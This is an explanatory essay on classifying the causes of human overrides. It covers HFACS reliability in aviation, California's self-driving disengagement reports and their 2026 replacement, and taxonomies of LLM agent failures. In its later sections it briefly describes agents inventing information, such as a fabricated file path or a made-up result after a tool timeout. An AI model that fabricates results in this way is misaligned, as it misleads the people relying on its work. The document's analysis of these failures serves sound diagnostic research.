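Agreement falls when coders work from whole reports. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011), air traffic controllers and human factors specialists taught themselves the system from a workbook, then coded the findings of 14 incident reports. Agreement on the category was 36.1% among the controllers and 34.5% among the specialists, though there were only seven coders. In another study that Ergai reviews, coders had to find the causes in the reports before classifying them, and agreed about 40% of the time.

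The US military added 147 detailed codes to its version of HFACS, with worse results. O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, asked 123 naval aviators on a safety course to code one of two real accidents. They generally agreed on which codes did not apply. At least half of the aviators chose the same code in 17 cases across the two accidents, but none of those codes reached O'Connor's threshold for substantial agreement. Two experts had assigned 21 codes to one accident and 26 to the other. The aviators matched the experts significantly more often than chance on only 6 of the 21 codes and 9 of the 26.

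Long lists of codes can make poor agreement look good. Suppose two investigators each tick 7 of the 147 codes, with none in common. They still agree on the 133 codes that neither ticked, so their overall agreement is 90%, even though their explanations are completely different. Working in teams doesn't remove the problem. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, divided 204 students into 30 mock investigation boards. Agreement between boards averaged at least 50% for 91.0% of the codes they left out, but for only 14.6% of the codes they selected.

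Burnham (2017), from the US Air Force Safety Center, concluded that the published studies did not support the reliability of HFACS. The Air Force had already stopped using the military version for its less serious ground accidents. Shappell replied that the military had added the detailed codes itself, and that cutting some of them would have been wiser than discarding the framework. Both positions fit the evidence fairly well. Trained people usually agree on the level of a cause that someone has already described, but agree much less about which detailed causes an accident had.

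The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* explains that relatively simple coding greatly improves the quality of the bureau's data. This favours short lists of categories for agent overrides as well. Automation could make coding more consistent, and *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) describes a language model trained to assign HFACS categories to NTSB records. But a model can be consistently wrong, and where experts disagree, it is unclear which answer should count as correct.

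### The dispute over root causes

Some safety researchers think that looking for the root cause is a mistake. Inglis, Smithson and colleagues (2010) point out in *Evaluation of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* that HFACS rests on a chain-of-events theory, in which one failure leads to another until the accident happens.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, proposed an alternative called STAMP in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). STAMP treats safety as a control problem. Each controller, whether a pilot, autopilot, airline or regulator, acts on a model of what it controls, and feedback keeps that model up to date. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, which is possible even if every component works as designed. Leveson's method for analyzing accidents with STAMP is called CAST (unrelated to the Commercial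 Aviation Safety Team). Investigators map who or what controlled what, then work out what each controller was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed right at the time.

In the Everglades crash, the autopilot switched modes much as its designers had intended. The crew thought it was still holding their altitude, even after a half-second chime sounded. A CAST analysis would examine why the feedback was so weak, how the crew divided their work and how the airline trained them, without choosing one of these as the root cause. An agent that reads an old list of orders is also working from outdated information.

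Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that investigators construct causes by deciding where to look and when to stop. Knowing the outcome also distorts their judgement. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than those who weren't, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it. This hindsight bias also affects the Everglades labels. Airlines didn't begin formal training in crew coordination until around 1980, so blaming the airline for not providing it in 1972 would judge the airline by a later standard. Similarly, anyone who reviews the duplicate-order trace already knows that order 102 was a present.

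Despite Leveson and Dekker's objections, somebody has to decide what to fix. Shappell and Wiegmann argue that without a framework for classifying errors, safety staff cannot aim their measures at particular causes or check whether those measures work. A full CAST analysis also takes too long for a company to do one for each of thousands of overrides.

Shappell and Wiegmann themselves warn against naming a "primary" cause, and the NTSB named both the seat and the stall in the take-off accident, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about whether investigators should rank the causes they find. For routine overrides, ranking seems reasonable if it is used to send the problem to the right team and the other findings stay on record. It is riskier when managers see only the top-ranked cause, because the cause nearest the accident is so often the operator's error.

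### Interventions on normal flights

Accident records leave out the flights on which pilots prevented an accident. In 2013 a working group of US regulators and industry experts published a study of how pilots use cockpit automation. The study drew partly on observers who rode in the cockpit on ordinary flights, and reported that pilots dealt with an equipment malfunction on about one flight in five. Nearly all of those flights ended safely. A pilot who disconnects a misbehaving autopilot has therefore found a fault and shown that human supervision is working. The same is true of someone who stops an agent or a driver who takes over from a self-driving car.

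A successful intervention can hide the fault. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused the flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX to keep pushing the nose down. The crew stopped this by switching off the electric trim, which the software was using to move the nose, and landed safely in Jakarta. Their notes for the maintenance staff mentioned several warnings but not that they had switched off the trim. The next morning the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators included the incomplete notes among the contributing factors.

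### Blame and confidential reports

Under international rules, accident investigations exist to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. SKYbrary's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2024), an article on an aviation safety reference site, describes the aim of HFACS in similar terms. One reason to avoid blame is that people who fear punishment are less likely to say what they did. Another is that investigators looking for someone to blame can stop at the pilot when the useful fix lies elsewhere. US law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions about probable cause out of lawsuits for damages.

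Investigators also need independence, because the organisations involved have an interest in the answer. The NTSB is separate from the aviation regulator and evaluates how well other government agencies prevent accidents. Manufacturers and airlines can contribute facts and propose a probable cause, but only NTSB staff take part in the analysis, according to a U.S. Coast Guard instruction on the process. Even so, the Arnolt Center's *Fly By* questions how independent the investigations can be when they rely so heavily on outside help. Companies that classify overrides of their own agents face a more direct conflict of interest, because labelling an override "unclear instructions" rather than "model error" shifts the blame from the company to the customer.

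Confidential reporting reveals events that investigators would otherwise not hear about. Shappell and Wiegmann note that managers without anonymous reporting or safety audits often learn of a problem only after an accident. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, controllers and others can report their own mistakes and near misses. NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

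These reports are often better evidence about reasons than the menus that doctors clicked through to override a drug warning. The reporters choose to write, explain events in their own words, and have some protection if they admit a mistake. The reports can also help people anticipate accidents, and *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) uses them to generate hazard scenarios with language models. But they can't reliably show how common each cause is, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

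## Driver takeovers of self-driving cars

From 2014 to 2026, California published a record of why people took over from self-driving cars. Companies that tested these cars on the state's roads had to report disengagements, or switches from automated to manual driving begun by either the driver or the system. The companies supplied the causes themselves, whereas independent investigators determine the cause of an aviation accident. California dropped the reports in April 2026 because they mixed system failures with drivers' precautions, a problem that affects most counts of overrides.

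### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* counted switching off the self-driving mode as a disengagement only when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. The rule applied to companies with a permit for testing, with or without a driver in the car, but not to cars run under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service.

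The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lists further exclusions in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Companies did not report tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation, or tests of any system below Level 3. Level 3, on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, is the lowest level at which the driver may stop watching the road.

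Test cars drove more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025, the last year for which the DMV released annual reports. Nearly half of those miles (4.192 million) were driverless, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. The DMV's announcement did not give the total number of disengagements. The reports also left out a lot of driving because commercial service was exempt. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

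*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) lists the nine fields that the disengagement form had by 2023. Most identified the company, the car, the date and the type of road. One recorded whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started the disengagement. Only the last field covered the cause, which the company described in its own words.

Many of these descriptions contain little information. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) quotes several, including "Disengage for a software discrepancy" from Waymo, "Planner not ready" from Volkswagen and "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion" from Uber. None of them describes what the car was doing or what else was on the road. Companies also tended to reuse their own templates, so Ward found only 312 distinct descriptions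 in the 6,584 reports for 2023. One template contains the phrase "Root cause: object, lane detection or other issue", which could cover any cause.

The DMV warned that the reports were not suitable for comparing companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because a company's disengagement rate depends not only on how well its cars drive, but also on where it tests them, how it defines a reportable event and what its equipment records. For example, drivers testing cars in city centres at rush hour have more reasons to take over than those testing on quiet suburban roads.

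### Sorting the descriptions into causes

The state did not provide categories for causes, so researchers created their own. Zhang and colleagues collected the reports released from 2014 to 2020. After removing descriptions of fewer than five words and all reports from Apple and Uber, which had repeated the same text many times, they had 14,282 reports. Three student workers marked the words that stated a cause and assigned each cause to a category, and the researchers trained a language model to do the same. It scored 0.90 out of 1 at finding causes, but a single model that had to both find and categorise them scored only 0.75.

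The researchers then compared the causes with who had begun the disengagement, for 9,511 of the reports:

| Cause | Begun by the system | Begun by the test operator | Share begun by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (detecting what is around the car) | 322 | 998 | 24% |
| Localisation and mapping | 106 | 221 | 32% |
| Planning (choosing a path and speed) | 775 | 1,423 | 35% |
| Control (steering, braking and accelerating) | 71 | 2,291 | 3% |
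| System, general | 429 | 560 | 43% |
| Test driver | 0 | 1,534 | 0% |
| Other drivers and vehicles | 1 | 337 | Under 1% |
| Environment | 38 | 185 | 17% |
| Other | 8 | 212 | 4% |
| All | 1,750 | 7,761 | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues group the rows for the test driver and for other drivers and vehicles under "human factors". Operators began 1,871 of these disengagements and the system began one. This split follows almost entirely from the definition, because the "test driver" row consists largely of takeovers that companies attributed to the driver's discomfort or caution, and a driver's unease doesn't make the system disengage. The table can't show that these takeovers were unnecessary. A driver may be uneasy because of a fault, such as the car braking too late. The name "human factors" could also mislead readers, since 337 of the takeovers concerned what other road users were doing.

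The system initiated about a third of the disengagements blamed on planning, but only 3% of those blamed on control. One plausible explanation is that a car can detect when its planner has failed to produce a path but cannot detect that it is steering or braking badly, so a person has to notice. If so, counting only the failures that a system detects in itself will miss whole classes of fault. Alternatively, companies may have written "control" whenever a driver disliked how the car moved, whatever the cause. The descriptions are too short to show which explanation is right.

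A disengagement started by the system also does not prove that the car was driving badly. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the Assembly's briefing, its driving system had shut down within the previous 2.5 seconds because a diagnostic check wrongly flagged a harmless rounding discrepancy as a sign that the car was in the wrong place. The shutdown caused the crash. Investigators established this by examining the software, and could not have done so from a one-line description.

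The results also depend heavily on which companies are in the sample. Operators began 82% of the disengagements in the table. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reviews an earlier study in which people began only 25%. In a sample of Waymo's reports from 2014 to 2016, people began about half. Decisions about which reports to discard also affect the results. Zhang and colleagues removed repeated texts, including Uber's description of its takeovers as precautionary, so their table probably understates how often companies gave caution as the reason.

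Ward instead used software to group the 2023 descriptions by their wording, then named the groups. The largest group contained more than half of the reports. Within it, Ward attributed 1,926 disengagements, or 29% of the year's total, to wrong predictions that led to an unsatisfactory plan for the car's movement. With so few distinct descriptions, a single company that reported often and used one template could account for most of that number, so it may not reflect an important weakness of self-driving cars in general. Tables like these are better evidence of how one company's explanations change over the years, provided that its templates, routes and instructions to drivers stay the same.

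### Takeovers followed by a crash

Crashes leave more evidence than ordinary takeovers, because the company has to file a separate collision report with an account of events. Song and colleagues read the reports of 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself until the collision or shortly before it. In 41 of them, a disengagement came first. The researchers matched these to the disengagement reports where they could, and sorted the causes as follows:

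| Cause of the disengagement | Number |
|---|---|
| Precaution by the operator | 19 |
| Reckless road user | 16 |
| Unwanted movement by the car | 3 |
| Planned as part of a test | 2 |
| Error by the operator | 1 |

Song and colleagues conclude that none of the 41 takeovers resulted from a problem with perception, hardware or software. Yet in the studies they review, system problems caused more than half of all disengagements, and in one study 89%.

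The choice of cases probably explains part of the difference. Disengagements rarely lead to crashes. Song and colleagues cite estimates of 0.5% and 0.8%. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian and the driver takes over in time, there is no crash, and the event does not appear in the table. In the 41 cases, the takeover came too late, made no difference or perhaps contributed to the collision. In most of the crashes, another road user hit the self-driving car. The zero is therefore weak evidence about how often faults in perception or software lead to takeovers.

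Some possible faults are also missing from the categories. "Unwanted movement" is a symptom. Something in the car presumably caused it, but the reports don't include the cause. "Precaution by the operator" gives the driver's motive but not the situation that prompted it. All 19 of these cases ended in a crash, so the danger may well have been real, although a sudden takeover can also cause a crash by surprising the driver behind. The researchers often could not tell whether the driver or the car had reacted to a reckless road user.

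Song and colleagues also found that companies had described some of these disengagements in their collision reports but left them out of their disengagement reports. If takeovers that preceded a crash were missing, less eventful ones probably were too.

### Reasons that drivers give

For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot or a test version of its Full Self-Driving software to find out what drivers themselves thought. Both are Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise at all times, so neither appeared in California's reports.

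Many of the drivers' reasons would fit the researchers' categories for test cars. Drivers took over because the car steered erratically, crept forward at junctions, chose the wrong lane or ran a red light. They also took over before anything had gone wrong, for instance on unfamiliar roads or in situations they did not expect the car to handle.

Other reasons had little or nothing to do with a fault. Some people took over because they enjoyed driving, were in a hurry or had reached the last part of a trip, where the car could not park itself. Others did so because a passenger was nervous, or because they were embarrassed by how the car must look to other drivers. A record of the car's speed and position would not show whether a driver feared a collision or was embarrassed to be holding up traffic.

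The drivers had also experienced disengagements that they could not explain. The software sometimes switched off because it classified the driver as inattentive, and some drivers said this happened while they were supervising it. In these cases, the software was overriding the driver and may have misclassified them.

The interviews show that drivers take over for these reasons, but not how common each reason is. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited participants through online groups for Tesla owners; 91% were men, and nearly a third were engineers. One researcher assigned all the categories. Professional test drivers have instructions about when to intervene, so they would presumably take over out of embarrassment less often.

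### Simulating the drive without the takeover

When a driver prevents a crash by taking over, there is no crash to show that the takeover was necessary, and that would have been the best evidence. Companies can try to make up for this by simulating what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports results from simulations of what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Each simulation starts from the recorded situation at the moment of the takeover and lets the driving software continue. If the simulated car touches another vehicle, a person or an object, Waymo counts a contact and estimates how serious it would have been.

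The paper covers more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all with a trained operator behind the wheel. There were 18 actual contacts, and if the simulations were accurate, the operators' takeovers prevented another 29. Waymo did not expect any of the 47 actual or simulated contacts to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. Nearly all of them, including the eight most serious, involved a mistake or a broken traffic rule by a human road user.

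The count depends on what other people would have done. The recording shows how they responded to a car that a human had just taken over, and they might have responded differently if the car had kept driving itself. Waymo therefore used models of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision. For example, if the test car would have stopped abruptly in front of a van, the takeover appears unnecessary when the van's driver is modeled as braking within a second, but the van hits the car when the driver is modeled as looking at a phone. Developers who rerun an LLM agent from a saved point have to make similar assumptions about how a user would have replied.

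Even an accurate simulation can't always show whether a takeover was justified or whether the car was at fault. If the car would have run a red light at an empty junction, the simulation shows no contact, but the driver was still right to stop it. A simulated contact indicates that the takeover was useful, but another driver may have caused the danger.

An earlier draft of California's rules would have required companies to describe the incident that would have happened without the disengagement. In a letter, Apple asked the DMV to remove this requirement because it called for speculation about events that had not occurred. Waymo's results are speculative in the same sense, though a simulation's assumptions are explicit, so other people can examine and change them. Outsiders would need the recordings and the driving software to do this properly, and Waymo controls both.

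*DRARL* (2025), a method for improving driving software with data from disengagements, searches the recorded scene for the reason instead. It predicts 1,000 possible futures for each nearby road user and looks for the moment when someone does something very improbable, such as a pedestrian suddenly accelerating. If it finds no such moment, it labels the disengagement "casual". In a test, it correctly identified 2,221 of 2,400 recorded frames (92.5%) as casual. The figure rose to 99.7% when the researchers assumed that only objects within 20 metres could cause a disengagement.

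This method could help companies sort large numbers of takeovers, but it relies on the cause being unusual behaviour by someone outside the car. If the car handles an ordinary scene badly, nobody outside it has done anything unusual, so the method might well label a justified takeover as casual.

### Why California dropped the reports

Companies had complained about the reports for years. In FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020), developers called them an irrelevant and inaccurate measure of technical progress. In its letter, Apple listed events it thought should not count, such as a driver choosing to take over when another vehicle approached too quickly, or a software bug that did not affect safety.

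The California DMV's 2025 draft rules would have increased disengagement reporting to once a month, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*. Companies jointly opposed this, and in December 2025 the DMV published a revised text that dropped the reports. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the DMV accepted the argument that the requirement led to burdensome reporting of routine events unrelated to safety. The final rules took effect on 28 April 2026.

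The California DMV concludes in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Drivers often took over for routine or discretionary reasons, especially during tests, so the numbers partly reflected how cautious a company was.

In its place, companies that test with a driver must now report each takeover that responds to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This is a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that keeps the system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. The definition includes cases where the system's performance is degraded or inhibited.

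Companies must also state the cause. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* has nine numbered categories: software, hardware, other road users, weather, road or traffic conditions, construction, loss of communication, other emergencies and collisions. Companies enter all that apply, so they need not pick a single root cause. The categories are easier to analyse than free text but much less detailed. For example, a failure to see a cyclist and a failure to plan a path around one would both be "software". The list also includes collisions, which are usually a result of a failure rather than its cause.

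The new rules also cover some cars in commercial service, which the old reports left out. Under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reports on testing start on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports on deployed cars are due by 30 September. Companies must also report miles driven, crashes, hard braking during tests, and immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away.

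### How the new rule changes the record

The effect on takeovers is easiest to see by applying both definitions to the same events, for a test car with a driver on board:

| Event | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| The driver takes over because the test has finished | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| The car is driving well, but the driver takes over near a school as a precaution | Reportable if the company decides that safety required it | Not reportable |
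| Another car swerves into the lane and the driver takes over to avoid it | Reportable | Reportable only if the company finds that its own system had failed |
| Every component works, but the software wrongly predicts that a cyclist will stop | Reportable if the driver has to take over for safety | Depends on whether the company considers this a malfunction |
| A laser sensor fails and the car tells the driver to take over | Reportable | Reportable |

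The second row shows the strongest case for the change. When the public judges companies by their disengagement rates, a company has a reason to discourage its test drivers from taking over, even though cautious drivers make testing safer. Under the new rule, a precautionary takeover does not harm the company's figures. A higher proportion of the remaining reports should also describe real faults, which would be more useful to the DMV than thousands of nearly identical sentences.

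The cyclist case is harder to classify. A wrong prediction by working software is a model error in the sense used for LLM agents, and a regulator would want to know about it. The DMV could insist that it counts as degraded performance, but a company could reasonably read "malfunction" and "on a sustained basis" as describing something more like a broken sensor. In Ward's analysis, wrong predictions caused 29% of the 2023 disengagements. If companies adopt the narrow reading, they will still report broken parts but will leave out many of the software's bad decisions.

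Under the old rule, a company that blamed a takeover on its driver's caution usually still filed a report, so researchers could see that explanation and question it. Now a company that gives the same explanation leaves the takeover out of its reports. A company that investigates its takeovers carelessly will find and report fewer system failures, so its figures will look the same as those of a company with better cars.

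Companies already had some of this discretion under the old rule. The DMV describes that rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, but the legal definition was narrower, and companies decided which takeovers met it. According to techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, a Cruise car ran a red light in San Francisco after its driver took control to avoid blocking a crosswalk. Cruise reportedly left this out of its report because it judged that the driver had not acted out of concern for safety and the technology had not failed. The disengagements that Song and colleagues found only in collision reports may have been left out for similar reasons. Under the new rule, companies have to make this kind of judgement about every takeover.

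Critics of the industry wanted to keep a broad measure. In comments on the draft rules, San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA (2025), asked for rates of disengagements, collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilisations. Assembly Bill 3061, from the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session, argued that the public was entitled to the highest level of transparency while the state decided how widely to allow self-driving cars, and that the law should therefore set minimum reporting requirements.

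Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that the cars of Nuro, a company working with Uber on a taxi service, averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, the final year of reports, down from 2,044 in 2024. Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of the problems of comparing it with rivals. But the rate alone cannot show whether Nuro's cars got worse, because the company might have moved to harder routes or told its drivers to be more careful. The drop still gives a regulator a good reason to ask Nuro why it happened.

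Some of the other new measures apply regardless of what the company thinks caused the event. A company must report hard braking whenever a car on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour slows by 3 metres per second or more, at a rate above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. It must report an immobilisation even if someone stopped the car on purpose, as activists did in 2023 by putting traffic cones on bonnets. These rules will cover some events that a company would prefer to explain away. But neither rule applies when a driver takes over smoothly on a slow city street just before the car would have hit someone. The DMV can demand more information about a failure or a collision, but only if it knows that one has happened.

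California could have reduced the burden while keeping the full count. A car's software can automatically log every switch to manual driving, and companies could submit that total with their explanation in a separate field. The DMV could then request recordings of a random sample of the takeovers that companies called precautionary and check how many followed a mistake by the car.

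## Telling model errors from faults in instructions, tools and environments

No regulator prescribes categories for the failures of LLM agents, so researchers have created their own. Huo and colleagues note that no single list yet covers the whole system, from tools and memory to communication between agents. Existing lists also label different things. Some labels describe a symptom, some mark the step where a run went wrong, and only a few identify the component that needs repair.

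### Symptoms, steps and components

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in systems where several agents work together. The modes fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and missing or faulty checks of the result. Most of the modes describe symptoms. An agent that "disobeys the task specification" may have had a poor prompt, a badly designed role or a model that could not follow the instruction. Cemri and colleagues note that similar behaviour can have different root causes.

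Some MAST labels also depend on whose interests the analyst considers. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that several MAST failure modes change meaning when the agents work for different people. For example, an agent that withholds information from another company's agent may be protecting its own user.

Annotators for *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) found 841 errors in 148 traces and recorded the location, category and impact of each. The categories cover reasoning, planning and "system execution", which includes wrong tool definitions, missing access keys and service outages. These labels come closer to identifying the faulty component, but not reliably. For example, timeouts count as system execution errors, although an agent can cause one by starting an infinite loop. *TRAIL* also doesn't identify which error made the run fail.

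In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) give each of 170 failed runs a single cause, based on the first failure from which the agent did not recover. Five of their nine categories describe the agent's behaviour: ignoring instructions or a plan, inventing information, making a malformed tool call, misreading a tool's output and misunderstanding the goal. The other four describe obstacles: missing information from the user, a request that no available tool can fulfil, a block by a safety policy or website, and a connection failure.

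The mix of these causes varies greatly with the type of work. Missing information accounted for a third of the failures in simulated retail service but none in a set of open-ended web and file tasks. A company therefore can't assume its own overrides have the same mix of causes as either.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for failures that developers could prevent without changing the model. In *Aegis*, they analysed 142 failed runs in customer service, file management, sales and medical records, and located the first subtask that went wrong in each. They named six failure modes after what the agent did: it failed to find information, lost track of where it was, mishandled a tool's output, broke a business rule, ignored the user's instruction or ran out of turns or tokens. Yet for every mode except ignored instructions, they propose changing the environment. For instance, a file tool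 reports the current folder after every move, and a booking tool refuses changes that the airline's rules forbid. Such changes raised success rates by 6.7% to 12.5%, depending on the type of work.

In one of these runs, however, the agent collected every customer-service handling time it needed and then miscalculated the average. A tool that returns the average prevents this error, but the data were complete and correct, so the fault was in the model, not the environment. When the researchers gave the model such lists of times with nothing else in the prompt, it averaged them correctly, and they attribute the original failure to a crowded prompt. Developers can use the same test to tell whether a model can't do a task or fails at it only when the prompt is crowded.

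| Taxonomy | What receives a label | What most labels describe | Where a broken tool or environment appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | A run by several agents | A symptom | It has no category of its own |
| TRAIL | Every error in a trace | A symptom or faulty component at a particular step | Under "system execution errors" |
| AgentRx | The first failure without recovery | The agent's behaviour at that step | Under "system failure", if there is an explicit error signal |
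| Aegis | The first subtask to fail | The agent's behaviour at that step | In the proposed repair rather than the label |

### One event, several labels

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) make the most direct attempt to separate the faulty component from the symptom. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, they record a failure's source separately from its type, the stage of the work and the capability involved. They label a failed tool call "agentic" if the agent invented a wrong argument, "non-agentic" if the request was valid but the service was down, and "mixed" if the tool returned a malformed response that the agent should have checked.

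They applied this scheme to 1,196 failures described on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, and classified 51.7% as agentic, 47.5% as non-agentic and 0.8% as mixed. The last figure probably understates how often causes combine, because a language model split each report into steps containing a single fault before anyone assigned a label. This would tend to separate a bad tool response from the agent's failure to check it. "Mixed" also includes cases where the evidence does not favour either source, so the label can mean either that both contributed or that the source is unclear.

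Nearly two-thirds of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. External tool failures make up 26.3% of all the GitHub failures, compared with 2.8% of those the researchers collected from academic papers. Li and colleagues caution that this difference may reflect what engineers and academics notice and report. Engineers file bug reports about things they can fix, while academics often write about reasoning and planning.

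An example from the Aegis study shows how much the choice of scheme matters. In the medical tasks, the tool that fetches a patient's records returns only some of them by default. Agents often didn't realise this and based their next steps on an incomplete history. The Aegis label below comes from the study itself, and the labels in the other rows come from applying each scheme's definitions to the same event.

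| Scheme | Probable label | What a team would repair |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Incomplete verification | The agent's checking |
| TRAIL | Misinterpreted tool output, or a tool definition issue if the description promised complete records | The model or the tool's description |
| AgentRx | Misinterpretation of tool output | The model |
| Aegis | Failure to navigate to the necessary information | The tool's output |
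| Li and colleagues | Mixed, if the agent should have checked | Both |
| Raj and colleagues | Tool fault, if unmarked partial output counts as one | The tool |

The Aegis repair was a message showing how many records existed and how many the agent had retrieved. It eliminated all ten of GPT-4.1's navigation failures in the tasks used to develop the repairs. Four runs then failed because the agents read more of the records and ran out of tokens. Fixing the right cause therefore doesn't guarantee that the next run will succeed, because the fix can expose a second problem.

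Two groups can also label the same trace differently because they disagree about which failures count. Who&When, another benchmark, attributed one failed run to a web-browsing agent that could not open some documents at step 3. Barke and colleagues instead blamed a file-reading agent that invented a file path at step 33, because the system had already worked around the first problem.

Their definition is also ambiguous. They describe the critical failure as the first "unrecoverable" one, but their annotators look for the first failure from which the agent *does not* recover. Suppose a tool times out once, and the agent makes up a result when it could have tried again. The timeout was recoverable, so by the written definition the cause is the invented result, a model error, while by the annotators' criterion it is the timeout, because the agent never recovered from it.

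Better definitions would remove only some of these disagreements. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that experts can reasonably blame different steps because they have different ideas of how the agent should have done the task. Annotators seem to agree more on broad questions, as with HFACS in aviation. Two annotators who labelled 150 of the GitHub failures agreed somewhat better on the source (kappa 0.71) than on the exact type (0.65). In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators using categories derived from MAST reached 0.81 on the kind of step that failed, but 0.62 on the main category of failure.

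### Five questions to ask about an override

For someone reviewing an override, the broad question is which component to repair. Five narrower questions can answer it in most cases:

| Question | Evidence needed | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Was the instruction sufficient? | Every instruction that applied, including the company's standing rules | Specification fault |
| Did the harness deliver it? | The exact input to the model, compared with the stored instructions and conversation | Harness fault |
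| Did the tool return the truth? | The tool's output, compared with its source at that moment | Tool failure |
| Was the environment as described? | Permissions, data and configuration, compared with what the agent had been told | Environment defect |
| Did the model choose reasonably on what it saw? | What a competent person would have done with the same input | Model error |

If all five answers are yes, the reviewer should look at the override itself, which may have been a precaution, a change of mind or a mistake.

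The model comes last because its behaviour is the easiest to see. A reviewer who opens the trace first will find something the agent could have done better, and may stop there. In one case from the AgentRx study, a database query failed because the endpoint, the address to which the agent sends its requests, was faulty. But most of the judge's evidence came from checks on whether the agent had written the query properly, which pointed to the wrong category.

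The reviewer should still answer all five questions, because a "no" to one does not settle the others. For example, if an agent could have asked about a gap in its instructions, the first and last answers are both no. The AgentRx label "underspecified user intent" combines the two, and its judge identified none of the retail failures that belonged under that label.

The third question has to cover completeness as well as accuracy. The records the medical tool returned were all correct, but the output gave a false impression of the patient's history because it didn't indicate that other records existed.

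The fifth question includes the words "on what it saw" so that reviewers don't judge the model with hindsight. The agent in the duplicate-order example could not have known that order 102 was a present, because the nine o'clock list showed the old address. To answer the question, the reviewer needs the model's full input and sometimes its reasoning. Raj and colleagues point out that the reasoning of many commercial models is hidden, so reviewers may not be able to see the real error.

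*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), an article on human judgement in autonomous systems, points out that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. Suppose the shop's database updates once an hour, as its documentation states, and customers can change an address at any time, as the shop promises. Both work as intended, but together they can lead an agent to cancel the wrong order. Someone responsible for the whole service has to decide which to change.

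### When a real fault and a stumble coincide

If two answers are no, a team that needs one main label has to choose between them. Raj and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, choose using the rule mentioned earlier. Under that rule, a broken environment, wrong grader, bad tool or dropped instruction "stays a non-model fault even if the agent also stumbled".

The rule applies only if the defect is "true in fact", so the model gets the blame when nobody has established a defect. This is why the judge at first blamed the model in the earlier example of the unanswered calendar invitation. Requiring evidence prevents developers from excusing every failure by vaguely blaming the environment. But without a thorough search, the judge will blame the model by default. In a test on 50 failed runs, the judge found only 5% of the benchmark's own defects on its first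 reading, and 50% after being told to read everything again.

The rule makes sense because a defect in a database or test will affect the next agent too, however well that agent behaves, so somebody has to repair it. The rule also counteracts the tendency to blame whatever is most visible in the trace. Finally, the agent's mistake may not have changed the outcome. In the calendar example, the test environment never delivered a reply, so a more patient agent would also have failed.

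The objection to the rule is that it excuses agents that recover poorly from problems such as website outages, moved files and expired permissions, when good recovery is a large part of what people want from an agent. An airline that attributed every pilot error after a malfunction to the equipment would never find out which pilots needed training. Other taxonomies hold the agent responsible for how it responds to a fault. Li and colleagues classify repeating a failed tool call and ignoring the error message as an agentic failure, to be fixed with retry limits and better monitoring. Deshpande and colleagues link poor recovery from a misconfigured environment to agents that drift from their goal.

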